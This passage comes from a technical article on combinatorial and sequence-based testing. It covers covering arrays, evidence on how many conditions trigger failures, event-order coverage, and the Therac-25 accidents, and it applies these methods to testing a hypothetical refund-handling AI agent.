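The tester therefore has to state the constraints before generating the array. *Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing* (2019) describes a version of *IPOG* that handles constraints. This version checks that the combinations it adds are possible, and it can skip the check for factors that appear in no constraint. Constraints can also imply other constraints. If customers ask for an exception only after a refusal, a supervisor message without an earlier refusal is impossible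 too.

Impossible combinations can make up a large share of the total. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) includes a test problem with nine factors and 15 constraints, in which 42 of the 144 pairs are impossible. If the tester forgot to exclude those pairs from the total, tests that covered all 102 possible pairs would score only 71%.

Serra and colleagues show that constraints, which forbid certain combinations, can increase or reduce the minimum number of tests. Covering all pairs of values for five yes/no factors takes at least six tests. In their example, forbidding one pair leaves the minimum at six, forbidding a second lowers it to five, and forbidding a third raises it back to six. A constraint leaves fewer combinations to cover, but it can also rule out the most efficient ways to cover the rest. In experiments with randomly chosen constraints, one to ten constraints generally increased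 the minimum, while twenty or more sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

Finding the minimum number of tests with constraints is NP-hard even for pairs of yes/no factors, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Serra and colleagues developed a faster approximate method that matched the minimum wherever their exact methods found one. It never produced more tests than ACTS on the problems it solved, although it ran out of time on some. They tested it only on pairs of yes/no factors, with up to 50 factors.

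### Measuring tests that already exist

A developer who already has hundreds of recorded sessions can label each one with its values for the chosen factors, identify which combinations appear, and write new tests only for those that are missing.

The NIST example with 79% coverage, from *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012), has four tests of four yes/no factors a, b, c and d: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The five missing pairs are a and b both 1, a and c both 1, a = 1 with d = 0, and the two cases in which b and c differ. Adding the test 1101 raises coverage to 21 of 24 pairs, adding 1011 raises it to 23, and adding 1010 completes it. The test 1011 is unnecessary, because 1101 and 1010 together cover all five missing pairs.

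The same four tests score 33% instead of 79% on a stricter measure, the share of factor pairs for which all four settings appear. Only two of the six pairs (b with d, and c with d) have all four. Both figures are correct, so a report of "two-way coverage" has to specify which measure it uses.

Large test sets can also have gaps. Kuhn and colleagues measured a set of more than 7,000 tests for spacecraft software with 82 factors. Engineers had designed the tests carefully, but without combinations in mind. The tests included every combination of settings for only 82% of the pairs of factors.

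### The guarantee

Suppose a failure occurs whenever certain values of t or fewer factors are present, whatever the values of the other factors. If those values can occur together, a covering array of strength t includes at least one test that contains them, even if nobody thought to look for that failure. The tester may still miss the failure if the agent fails only on some runs or if the oracle doesn't recognize it. Coverage also doesn't guarantee a test for failures that depend on the order of events or on a condition that isn't among the factors.

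The guarantee also requires that all the cases the tester groups under one value affect the failure in the same way. If "tool error = yes" always means a timeout in the tests, but the agent fails only when the payment system denies it access, an array can cover every combination and never trigger the failure. When the cases are grouped correctly, a covering array of strength t triggers every failure that t or fewer of the modeled conditions are enough to cause.

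## Do failures depend on only a few conditions?

A covering array of strength 3 guarantees nothing about failures that need four conditions, so its value depends on how many conditions failures usually need. For conventional software, the empirical answer is the interaction rule: one or two conditions trigger most failures, progressively fewer failures need three or more, and very few need more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* traces the rule to studies NIST carried out between 1999 and 2004. It concludes that tests covering all four-way to six-way combinations can, "within reason", count as "effectively exhaustive".

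### The failure reports behind the rule

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analyzed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large NASA system that collects and stores scientific data. For each failure, they counted the conditions that had to hold at the same time. For example, a microwave oven failure that requires both high power and a 20-minute timer setting has a count of two. In the NASA system, 67% of the failures required only one condition, 93% required at most two, and 98% required at most three. Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues (2020) also cite these figures in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*.

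Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared these results with earlier data on other kinds of software. The medical device data covered 15 years of U.S. recalls. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 were described in enough detail to count the conditions. Tests of all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those 109 flaws. The other three needed more than two conditions, but none needed more than four.

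In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of the documented failures required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six. Some of the higher counts may be overestimates, because when a bug report left it unclear whether a condition mattered, the researchers assumed that it did.

Testing all pairs of inputs worked less well on the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. The tests found over 80% of two kinds of bug in its planner, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface. Nobody investigated how many conditions it took to trigger the missed bugs. This is unfortunate, because the Remote Agent chose its own actions and so resembles an AI agent more than the other systems do.

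In the data, failures in products already in use needed fewer conditions than failures in systems under development, although one might expect long testing to remove the simple bugs and leave the complicated ones. Some famous accidents also had simple triggers. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than that of the previous model, and a zero in one database field brought down the network of the warship USS Yorktown. But Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also mention the Mars Pathfinder, whose critical processes locked up only after a complex series of events.

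NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an early summary of the evidence, adds data on network security software and on a module for preventing aircraft collisions. The largest number of conditions needed to cause a failure in each study was between four and six, although researchers had planted the errors in the collision module. The summary calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". In a later FAQ, NIST says it has never seen a failure that involved more than six conditions.

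The number of factors needed to trigger a failure also depends on the type of bug. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) compares "Bohrbugs", which depend only on direct factors and are often easy to reproduce, with "Mandelbugs", which depend on at least one indirect factor, such as timing or the state of the surrounding system. The Mandelbugs needed more factors on average. An agent's hidden state is an indirect factor, so the lower counts for Bohrbugs may not apply to agents.

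### What the reports leave out

The counts include only failures that somebody noticed, reported and understood. In the medical device data, 233 of the 342 recalls lacked the detail needed to count the conditions involved. Testing pairs of conditions would have detected only 106 of the 342 flaws (31%) if all 233 needed three or more conditions, and 99% if none did. The true figure is probably much nearer 99%, but failures with simple triggers are easier to diagnose and describe, so 97% is likely too high.

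Failures with many conditions also occur less often, which keeps them out of bug reports. Suppose a program has 20 settings with ten values each, and users choose the values at random. A failure that needs particular values of six settings will occur once in a million uses, and one that needs twelve will occur once in a trillion. The program could contain thousands of twelve-condition failures without anyone reporting one. These failures matter little to a developer who only wants the product to work in normal use, but they matter more if attackers search for unusual inputs or if the product is later used in a way that makes the rare conditions common.

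Testers also have some freedom in what they count as one condition. The Ariane 5's velocity was a single condition, but the rocket had to fly to reach it. Similarly, a tester of the refund agent can treat "the summary records the claim as a fact" as one condition, even though it takes a customer's claim, a long conversation and a summarization error to bring it about. This is a one-way failure for a tester who can write the summary directly, but a tester who can only send messages has to discover the whole sequence.

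Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo wrote that testing all combinations of *n* parameters is equivalent to exhaustive testing if *n* or fewer parameters trigger every fault, the variables have few possible values, and the software's behavior is "not dependent on complex event sequences". They warned that the method might work less well when the behavior does depend on such sequences. An agent's behavior does, so we can't tell from the NIST counts alone how many events it takes to trigger an agent's failures.

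### Failures that depend on order

Two studies of conventional software did count ordered events. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues randomly sampled 198 serious failures reported by users of five systems that store or process data across many machines. They worked out the smallest number of input events, such as starting a service, writing to a file or losing contact with a machine, that would trigger each failure. They reproduced 73 of the failures.

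*Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) studied 105 concurrency bugs, which appear only when parts of a program running at the same time act in a particular order. The bugs came from the database MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and the office suite OpenOffice. An event in this study is much smaller, either a single memory access or the acquisition or release of a resource such as a lock.

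| Smallest number of events needed | Failures of distributed systems (Yuan and colleagues) | Concurrency bugs (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 24% |
| 3 | 17% | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 11% |
| More than 4 | 5% | 8% |

Four or fewer events were enough for 95% of the failures in one study and 92% in the other. Failures most often needed two or three events, whereas in the NASA data they most often needed one condition. Order mattered in 88% of the distributed-system failures that needed several events, or about two-thirds of all failures in the sample. A test plan that tracked only which events occurred, and not their order, could therefore have missed most of the failures.

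A failure in the file system HDFS shows how the order of events matters. A user uploads a block of data, which the system stores on one machine and lists for copying as version 100. The user then adds to the block, making it version 101, but the list still has the old number. When a second machine starts, the system tries to copy version 100 to it from the first. The copy fails because the first machine no longer has that version, so the data stays on only one machine. If the second machine had started before the user added to the block, the version numbers would have matched. An agent that relies on an outdated note in its memory could fail similarly.

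A failure that depends on only a few conditions can still be hard to find. Yuan and colleagues point out that an event often has to meet exact requirements, such as writing to one particular block, so a test of every ordering of "write", "append" and "start" could still miss the failure. Some triggers involve quantities. One failure in the database Redis required more than 1,024 machines or connections, and MySQL kept crashing under a heavy load because its programmers had underestimated how long a busy thread might wait for a lock. About a quarter of the failures that involved starting a service occurred on systems that had been running for a long time. The database HBase, for example, starts splitting a table only when the table has grown past a certain size. A tester can force the split immediately, but only if they know that HBase splits tables.

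Lu and colleagues also explain why so few events are usually enough. Even in a server with hundreds of threads (parts of a program that run side by side), most threads interact closely with only a few others. Of the 105 bugs, 101 involved at most two threads. Testers could therefore try every order within small groups of memory accesses instead of every order of all accesses. The number of cases would grow polynomially with the number of accesses rather than exponentially.

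Both samples favor failures that people understood. Lu and colleagues searched more than 500,000 bug reports for words such as "race" and "deadlock", picked about 500 with a clear explanation and a fix, and kept the 105 that were concurrency bugs. They note that users underreport these bugs because they are hard to reproduce. Yuan and colleagues also used only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved.

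A newer study, *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in the core of the Linux operating system. One or two threads were enough to reproduce 98.5% of the 200 concurrency bugs it examined. But 27.5% of the bugs required a specific interrupt (a signal, usually from hardware, that makes the processor pause its current task). And 45% could not appear on the virtual machines used by the kernel's leading automated testing service, because those machines lacked the necessary hardware or settings. On average, kernel concurrency bugs survived for 1,258 days, compared with 765 for kernel bugs in general. A failure that depends on only a few conditions can therefore last for years if the tests leave out one of them.

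### Comparisons with random testing

If the interaction rule holds, covering arrays should find more failures than the same number of random tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei checked this in *Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation*, using a program that simulates computer networks. The program had 14 settings and about 31 million possible configurations, and they looked for ones in which the network deadlocks, meaning its parts wait for each other forever. They ran each set of tests with five amounts of network traffic and repeated the random method eight times. The table gives the range across the five amounts of traffic.

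| Strength | Number of tests | Deadlocks found by the covering array | Deadlocks found by random tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 161 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 10.1 to 13.3 |

Random tests did slightly better than the array for pairs but worse than the array for four-way combinations. Kuhn and his coauthors explain the first result by coverage beyond pairs, since the 28 random tests included about 50% of the four-way combinations and the array for pairs included only 43%.

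The differences are small, though. Deadlocks occurred in about 2% of runs, so any 28 tests would find about half a deadlock on average, and the array may have found none by chance. The runs with different amounts of traffic reused the same configurations, so they are closer to one comparison than to five. The advantage in coverage is more certain. Random testing needed on average about three times as many tests as an array did to cover every four-way combination.

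*Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* (Nie et al., 2015) compared how well the three methods hit the combinations that cause failures. When the strength of the covering array matched the size of the combination, the difference was usually only 10% to 30%. The paper also found that adaptive random testing, which aims to make each test as different as possible from the others, can do considerably better than plain random testing, depending on how it is implemented.

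Ahmed and colleagues found a much clearer exception to the idea that four-way tests find nearly all faults. They took 37 programs that control trains and made 1,368 faulty versions, each with one small change, such as replacing an AND with an XOR. Tests covering all pairs of inputs detected 52% of the faults in an average program, three-way tests 57% and four-way tests 61%. These differences were not statistically significant, even though the average number of tests rose from 20 for pairs to 106 for four-way tests. Some of the changed programs may behave exactly like the originals, in which case no test could detect the change, but this probably doesn't account for all of the 39% that four-way tests missed.

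The four-way tests of the train programs reached 88% of the branches on average, a branch being a point where a program takes one of two paths. Tests of strength 4 must reach every path that four or fewer of the modeled inputs can open, so NIST treats branch coverage well below 100% as a sign that the tester has left something out of the model. The remaining branches may need five or more inputs at once, or values that the engineers hadn't listed. They may also depend on state and timing, which Ahmed and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. These programs contain timers, and a timer's output depends on how long an input has been on as well as on its current value. The programs' behavior therefore depends on history, and the combinations of inputs did worst on these programs.

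### Does higher coverage mean finding more faults?

A tester who can't cover every combination may still want to know whether 80% coverage is better than 60%. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) generated more than 270,000 sets of random and adaptive random tests for eight programs, and compared various coverage measures with the share of faults each set detected. The best measure overall was the percentage of three-way combinations covered. They suggest that the percentage for pairs reaches 100% too soon to separate good test sets from better ones, while there are so many larger combinations that their percentages all stay low.

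Three-way coverage accounted for 59% of the variation in fault detection on average (R² = 0.59), but R² differed widely between programs. It was about 0.89 for the text editor sed and the code generator flex, 0.25 for the build tool make, and 0.31 for the compression program gzip. In versions of gzip where only 40% or 60% of the factors varied, R² was below 0.10.

Even the average correlation probably overstates how well coverage predicts fault detection. The sets contained between 2 and 50 tests, and larger sets both cover more combinations and find more faults, so some of the correlation is an effect of size. For three of the programs, the study defined each fault as a list of value combinations and counted it as found when a test contained one of them. This assumes that combinations of the modeled factors cause the faults, which is part of what needs testing. When the study left factors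 out, it also removed the faults that had become undetectable. The results therefore apply to testers who have already chosen the right factors.

### From written code to learned behavior

One reason to expect something like the interaction rule in AI agents is that it has held for databases, browsers, medical devices and operating systems, which different people wrote for different purposes. The studies of ordered events found similarly small numbers. The argument from rarity also applies to agents, since users will seldom encounter a failure that needs many unusual conditions, whether a programmer wrote the behavior or a model learned it. Much of an agent is also ordinary software, and the refund agent may pay twice after a misleading payment error for the same reasons that any other program would. Some failures of the model itself also depend on only a few conditions. In Chen's experiment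 with summaries, the loss of a single rule was enough to cause one.

The rule may not hold for agents. In written code, failures depend on few conditions because programmers write decisions that test one or a few variables at a time and divide programs into parts that interact in limited ways. A language model has no such structure that a tester can inspect, and nothing in its design limits a decision to six pieces of the text in its context window. Data on agents would also be harder to collect. A programmer can usually find the faulty line and work out which conditions reach it, but a developer who retrains a model to remove a failure may never learn what triggered it.

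However, a failure that requires many conditions can still be easy to find. Suppose the refund agent gives in whenever at least six of the ten events in its history have occurred, because each adds a little pressure. No five events are enough, so this is a six-way failure. Yet if a tester flips a coin for each event, 38% of random tests trigger the failure, because 386 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes contain at least six events. If the agent gave in only when six particular events had occurred, 1.6% of tests would trigger the failure. Both failures have the same interaction strength, but random tests trigger the first 24 times as often. If models mostly add up many weak signals, their failures could break the interaction rule and still turn up in a modest number of varied tests. But models that respond to rare, exact combinations could pass thousands of tests before one fails.

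It seems reasonable to test agents for small combinations first, since some of their failures certainly have small triggers and these are the easiest to find. But the data from conventional software don't justify treating six conditions as a ceiling for agents, or calling a set of four-way tests "effectively exhaustive". In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues instead suggested collecting a long record of failures for one type of application, finding the largest number of conditions that any of them needed, and testing combinations one condition larger. For agents, this would mean recording how many events are enough to cause each known failure.

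## How can tests cover the order of events?

A covering array guarantees that some session contains both a tool error and a user correction, but the error might come first in every such session. To test order, the tester has to run the same events in different sequences. The refund agent's ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders if each occurs once. If a failure depends on the order of only two or three events, a handful of sessions is enough to include the order that triggers it.

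### Every order of a few events

Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues call such a set of sessions a sequence covering array in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (2012). Each test contains every event exactly once. For any t events, each possible order appears in at least one test, possibly with other events in between.

For t = 2, two tests are enough for any number of events. One test runs the events in any order, and the other runs them in reverse. Each pair of events then occurs in both orders, so two sessions cover all 90 ordered pairs of the refund agent's events.

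Three events have six possible orders, and each test can show only one of them, so t = 3 takes at least six tests. Six are enough for four events. This is Kuhn and colleagues' example, with four of the refund agent's events filled in:

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | Request for an exception | History summarized | Tool error |
| 2 | History summarized | Claim of authority | Tool error | Request for an exception |
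| 3 | History summarized | Request for an exception | Tool error | Claim of authority |
| 4 | Tool error | Claim of authority | History summarized | Request for an exception |
| 5 | Tool error | Request for an exception | History summarized | Claim of authority |
| 6 | Request for an exception | Claim of authority | Tool error | History summarized |

Each of the 24 three-event orders occurs in exactly one test. Only Test 4 can reveal a failure that requires a customer to claim a manager's approval, a summary to then record the claim as fact, and the customer to later ask for an exception.

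For all ten events, Kuhn and colleagues' method needs 14 tests to cover every three-event order and 72 to cover every four-event order. *Sequence Covering Arrays* (Chee, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) lists smaller sets of 9 and 55 tests, found by later searches. It also cites a proof that six tests can't cover every three-event order when there are more than four events, so the minimum for three-event orders of ten events is between 7 and 9 tests.

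Adding events requires few extra tests, but increasing t, the number of events in each order, requires many more. With 80 events, Kuhn and colleagues' arrays have 42 tests for three-event orders and 264 for four-event orders. The number of tests is at least t!, which is 120 for five-event orders, 720 for six and 5,040 for seven. Gentle, Horsley and Wanless (2024) proved in *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* that 5,040 tests can't cover all seven-event orders when there are more than nine events.

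Every session contains all ten events, but these tests also cover some absences. When a customer asks for an exception, for example, the events that come later in the session haven't happened yet. An array for t = 3 puts any two other events before and after the request in every combination, so when the request arrives, the agent will have seen both events in some session, neither in another, and only one of them in others. Kuhn and colleagues use the same observation to prove that an array for three-event orders of n events needs at least as many tests as a covering array for pairs of n − 1 yes/no factors.

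### A greedy method and its reversal step

Kuhn and colleagues build their arrays by repeating three steps until the tests cover every t-event order:

1. Generate many random orderings of the events.
2. Count how many uncovered t-event orders each one contains, and add the best one to the tests.
3. Add the reverse of that test as well.

The reversed test always covers as many new orders as the chosen test. The method adds each test together with its reverse, so if the earlier tests cover an order such as a, b, c, they also cover c, b, a. This means that if a, b, c is new in the chosen test, c, b, a is also new, and the reversed test covers it.

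The number of tests grows slowly because a random ordering contains any given three-event order with probability 1/6, so on average it covers a sixth of the orders not yet tested. The best of many random orderings usually covers more. Even if each new test only matched the average, 37 tests would cover all 720 three-event orders of ten events.

The reversal step avoids a search, but it doesn't always reduce the number of tests. Chee and colleagues ran their own greedy method with and without automatic reversals. For ten events and t = 3, it needed 14 tests with reversals and 12 without. For t = 4, it needed 56 with reversals and 57 without, and the researchers couldn't explain the pattern.

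### Connecting equipment in different orders

The first application was a US Air Force system in which a laptop exchanges data with several devices. The test procedure had eight steps: booting the system, opening an application, running a scan and connecting five peripherals. Experience had shown that some peripherals might fail if their partner devices were missing during startup. Of the 40,320 possible orders, about 7,000 were valid and meaningfully different. That was far too many to test, because someone had to connect the devices by hand each time.

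The testers had previously used Latin squares, in which each event occurs once at every position. For four events, a Latin square has four tests and covers only half of the three-event orders. The array above covers all of them with six tests.

For the new tests, the testers always booted the system first and generated a 12-test array for the other seven steps. In six of the tests, the scan came before the application was open, which is impossible. When the two steps were next to each other, the testers swapped them. They replaced each of the other invalid tests with several valid versions, and the final table lists 18 tests. These tests still cover all 195 three-event orders that can occur among the seven steps.

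The tests found several errors that no order of two events could explain. Kuhn and colleagues write that a two-test array would have missed these errors. This is likely but not certain, because a list of events and its reverse also contain about a third of the three-event orders. For confidentiality reasons, they could not describe the system in detail, and they don't report the number of errors or compare their array with 18 random orders. Their result is good evidence that failures can depend on the order of three events, but it doesn't show that their array finds such failures better than random orders do.

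### Orders that cannot occur

Under the constraints assumed earlier for the refund agent, a refusal has to come before a request for an exception, and the request before a supervisor's message, so a valid list of events can't be reversed. Two sessions can still cover every possible ordered pair if the tester puts these three events first in one session and last in the other, keeping their order, and reverses the order of the other seven between sessions. This covers 87 of the 90 pairs, and the other three can't occur.

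The constraints exclude 68 of the 720 three-event orders. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (Elyasaf, Farchi and colleagues, 2022) defines coverage so that an order counts only if at least one possible session contains it, which leaves these 68 out of the total. This definition also allows events to repeat. When the rules are more complicated, a tester can draw a diagram of the system's states and the events that lead from one to the next, and generate only sequences that follow the diagram. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2012) developed such a method.

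The agent decides whether to approve or refuse a refund, so the tester can't schedule those decisions. The tester can only arrange cases that should lead to each decision and then record the order in which the decisions occurred.

One passing session also doesn't prove that every session with the same three-event order will pass. Elyasaf and colleagues give two reasons: the tester may be wrong to assume that the other events don't matter, and testers rarely control everything that affects the outcome.

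### Several conditions at every step

Sequence covering arrays treat each step as a single event that occurs only once. In a persistent session, the refund agent might instead handle a series of customers, and each case could combine several conditions, such as a tool error and a claim of authority. The rows of an ordinary covering array can describe these cases, but the order of the cases matters when the agent is not reset between them.

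In their work on state-based systems, Kuhn and colleagues describe a program that fails if one write fills a file from the start and a second write then continues from the end. Their six-row covering array contains both kinds of write, but the continuing write comes first, so the tests pass unless two rows are swapped.

An ordered combination cover is a series of steps in which every possible chain of s t-way combinations occurs in order. Other steps may come between the combinations in a chain, and a chain may contain the same combination more than once. Ten yes/no factors have 180 two-way combinations, which form 180³ = 5,832,000 chains of three.

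Kuhn and colleagues proved that testers don't need to check each chain separately, which would be slow. A series covers every chain of s combinations exactly when it contains s covering arrays of strength t, one after another. These arrays are enough because the first contains the first combination of any chain, the second contains the second, and so on.

We can see why a shorter series fails by dividing it into blocks. The first block starts at the beginning and ends as soon as every combination has appeared, so its last step contains some combination c₁ that appeared nowhere earlier. The second block starts at the next step and ends in the same way, so its last step contains a combination c₂ that the rest of that block lacks. We keep forming blocks until the remaining steps no longer include every combination.

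If this produces only s − 1 complete blocks, some combination cₛ is missing from the remaining steps. In the chain c₁, c₂, …, cₛ, the first combination can't occur before the end of the first block, so the second can't follow it before the end of the second block, and so on. The last combination would have to come after all the complete blocks, where it is missing, so the series doesn't contain this chain. If there are fewer blocks, the same argument gives a shorter missing chain, and every longer chain that begins with it is missing too.

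Six cases cover all pairs of the refund agent's ten factors. A tester who runs these six cases three times in a row, without a reset, therefore covers all 5,832,000 chains of three pairs in 18 steps. No shorter series could, because covering all pairs once takes at least six cases. For recorded sessions, Kuhn and colleagues wrote Corder, a program that measures how many chains a series covers and lists the missing ones.

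### Adjacent steps

Some failures occur only if the combinations come in consecutive steps. To cover all such chains, Kuhn and colleagues use a de Bruijn sequence, a circular sequence drawn from k symbols that contains every string of length s exactly once. For the symbols A and B and strings of length two, AABB is such a sequence. It contains AA, AB and BB, and the last B followed by the first A gives BA. Written as a line, the sequence becomes AABBA, with the first A repeated at the end to keep BA.

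The tester numbers the k rows of a covering array and uses the numbers as the symbols. The circular sequence has kˢ symbols, and repeating its first s − 1 symbols at the end gives kˢ + s − 1 steps. Every series of s rows then appears somewhere in consecutive steps, so every chain of s combinations does too.

For a six-row array and s = 3, this takes 6³ + 2 = 218 steps, compared with 18 when other steps may come between. A shorter series might work, since each row contains many pairs at once. With ten yes/no factors, any three consecutive steps contain 1/64 of the chains, so covering every chain takes at least 66 steps.

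### A thousand orders in thirty steps

The result about successive covering arrays also applies to single events. If each step contains one of the refund agent's ten events, a list of all ten is a covering array of strength 1, so running the list three times in one session covers every ordered triple of events. For any triple x, y, z, the first pass contains x, the second contains y and the third contains z. The session therefore covers all 10³ = 1,000 triples in 30 steps, including those that repeat an event, such as "tool error, tool error, claim of authority".

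A tester could truthfully report 100% coverage of three-event orders after this one session, but passing it would justify very little confidence.

One problem is that the events in between may cancel an effect. For example, an agent might make a wrong payment when a claim of authority is followed by a tool error, unless a supervisor writes to it between the two. If the list has the tool error second, the claim fifth and the supervisor's message last, every tool error that follows a claim is in a later copy of the list, so a supervisor's message always comes between them. The session then contains the dangerous order several times but never triggers the failure. More generally, each event always has the same neighbors, so the session contains only 10 of the 100 possible adjacent pairs. After the first copy of the list, every event is also already in the history.

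An early failure also spoils the rest of the test. If the agent pays the wrong customer, the payment database and the conversation are no longer what the tester intended. A tester who has to stop after ten steps has covered only 120 of the 1,000 triples, and one who stops after twenty has covered 780. With 14 separate sessions and a full reset before each, a failure in one session doesn't affect the others.

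A failure late in the session is also hard to explain. By step 30, the agent has seen all 100 ordered pairs of events, and any of them could have combined with the last event to cause the failure. The length of the history or the repetition of an event could also be responsible. If a ten-event session fails at its last event, only 36 pairs came before it. The tester can rule out some of them if they also came before that event in sessions that passed, provided the agent behaves consistently.

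Elyasaf and colleagues describe a stricter version of coverage, in which the events of a chain may not appear anywhere else in the test. The 30-step session scores zero on this measure because every event occurs three times. It is still an easy way to look for lasting effects, such as a false note in the agent's memory that no later event corrects.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, shows why adjacency and timing matter. It gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*), and three of them died.

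In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a patient for electron beam treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e", and quickly pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on. The patient should have received 180 rads. Simulations later suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, and he died five months later.

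Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put it back into service, and the same sequence killed another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator and traced the malfunction to the speed of typing. Even after he reported this, an AECL engineer couldn't reproduce the error until Hager explained that the steps had to be performed quickly.

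The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error, the software checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If the operator changed X-ray to electron later in those eight seconds, the turntable moved to the position for electrons while the beam kept its X-ray settings. A tester who typed slowly could have covered the order "choose X-ray, change to electron, turn on the beam" many times and seen nothing wrong.

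People who used the machine in unusual ways were more likely to trigger the error. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error but had separate hardware that prevented an overdose. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students started using it, and then the problem disappeared for months. Leveson and Turner report that the students made many different mistakes and edited the settings in creative ways. A physicist there traced the blown fuses to certain editing sequences.

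Kuhn and colleagues argue that an adjacent ordered combination cover would have guaranteed a test of the fatal sequence. Their model has four yes/no factors: whether enough time has passed since the last input, and whether the operator has selected X-rays, selected electrons, and turned on the beam. The failure occurs when one particular setting of all four factors immediately follows another. Covering only pairs of factors wouldn't guarantee a test of that sequence, so the tests must cover combinations of all four (strength 4). X-rays and electrons can't both be selected, which leaves 12 settings, and the de Bruijn construction covers every ordered pair of consecutive settings in 12² + 1 = 145 steps.

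This would have been practical, but Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they knew about the flaw when they built the model. A tester in 1985 would have had to think of including time as a factor and choose a delay short enough to expose the flaw.

The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause, which tests covering every short chain of events would not reveal. While the machine was being set up, its software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the machine's position whenever the counter was not zero. The counter could hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. According to Leveson and Turner, the overdose occurred because the operator pressed the "set" button just as this happened.

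Covering orders of three or four events doesn't test 256 repetitions followed by a precisely timed keypress. Repeated attempts at random moments would have had a better chance of finding the failure. If the keypress was equally likely to fall on any pass, each attempt with the machine in the wrong position had a 1 in 256 chance of triggering the failure, and 766 attempts would have had a 95% chance of finding it.

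### Random orders with a guaranteed chance of success

Testers can also use random orders instead of a sequence covering array. If the tester shuffles the refund agent's ten events for each session, 53 sessions contain every three-event order with a probability of at least 95%, by the same union bound as for random combinations. Fourteen shuffled sessions contain 92% of the orders on average, so here too an array saves the most sessions when the tester needs every order.

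How the tester randomizes the order of events can matter more than how many tests they run. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, studied programs with several threads, where a scheduler decides which thread takes the next step. Suppose a failure occurs only if one thread completes 20 steps before another takes its first. A scheduler that chooses between the two threads by coin flip at every step will produce this order about once in a million runs.

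Their scheduler makes far fewer random choices. It gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. In the example, this produces the right order half the time.

More complicated failures need additional switches between threads. Burckhardt and colleagues define the depth of a bug, d, as the smallest number of ordering constraints, such as "a happens before b", that are enough to trigger it. To look for bugs of depth d, the scheduler also picks d − 1 random steps at which the thread that is running drops to a very low priority. For a program with at most n threads and k steps, each run then finds a given bug of depth d with a probability of at least

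1 / (n · kᵈ⁻¹)

The factor 1/n is the chance that the thread that must wait starts with the lowest priority. Each factor 1/k is the chance that a switch comes at the right step. The bound holds even if the tester knows nothing about the bug except its depth.

Burckhardt and colleagues compared their scheduler with running programs under heavy load and with inserting random delays. The table gives the percentage of runs that triggered a known bug:

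| Program | Heavy load | Random delays | Random priorities | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT | 6% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-LU | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-Barnes | 0.7% | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| Pbzip2 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0.002% |

For Pbzip2 and Dryad, the scheduler did thousands of times better than its guarantee, because a program often has several places where a switch would trigger the same bug. The result for Splash-Barnes was slightly below the guarantee, possibly because the implementation sometimes changed priorities to keep programs from getting stuck, which the proof doesn't cover.

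Carefully designed random methods still do well in more recent comparisons, but other methods have outperformed the one from Burckhardt and colleagues. In *REINS* (2026), a method in which an AI agent suggests which orders to try found the bugs in 48 of 52 programs, compared with 43 or 44 for Burckhardt and colleagues' method, depending on its settings, and 35 for choosing a random thread at every step. *Fray* (2025) reports that partial-order sampling, a newer random method, also outperforms Burckhardt and colleagues' method. According to *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025), random schedulers tend to beat systematic ones on large programs, and companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have used them.

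A tester of the refund agent could treat the customer, the payment system and the supervisor as three threads. If they supply 30 events in total, then under the formula each session has at least a 1/90 chance of triggering a given failure of depth 2, so 269 sessions would have at least a 95% chance of finding it. This assumes that the tester fully controls when each event arrives and that the right order always causes the failure. If that order caused the failure only half the time, the guaranteed chance per session would fall to 1/180.

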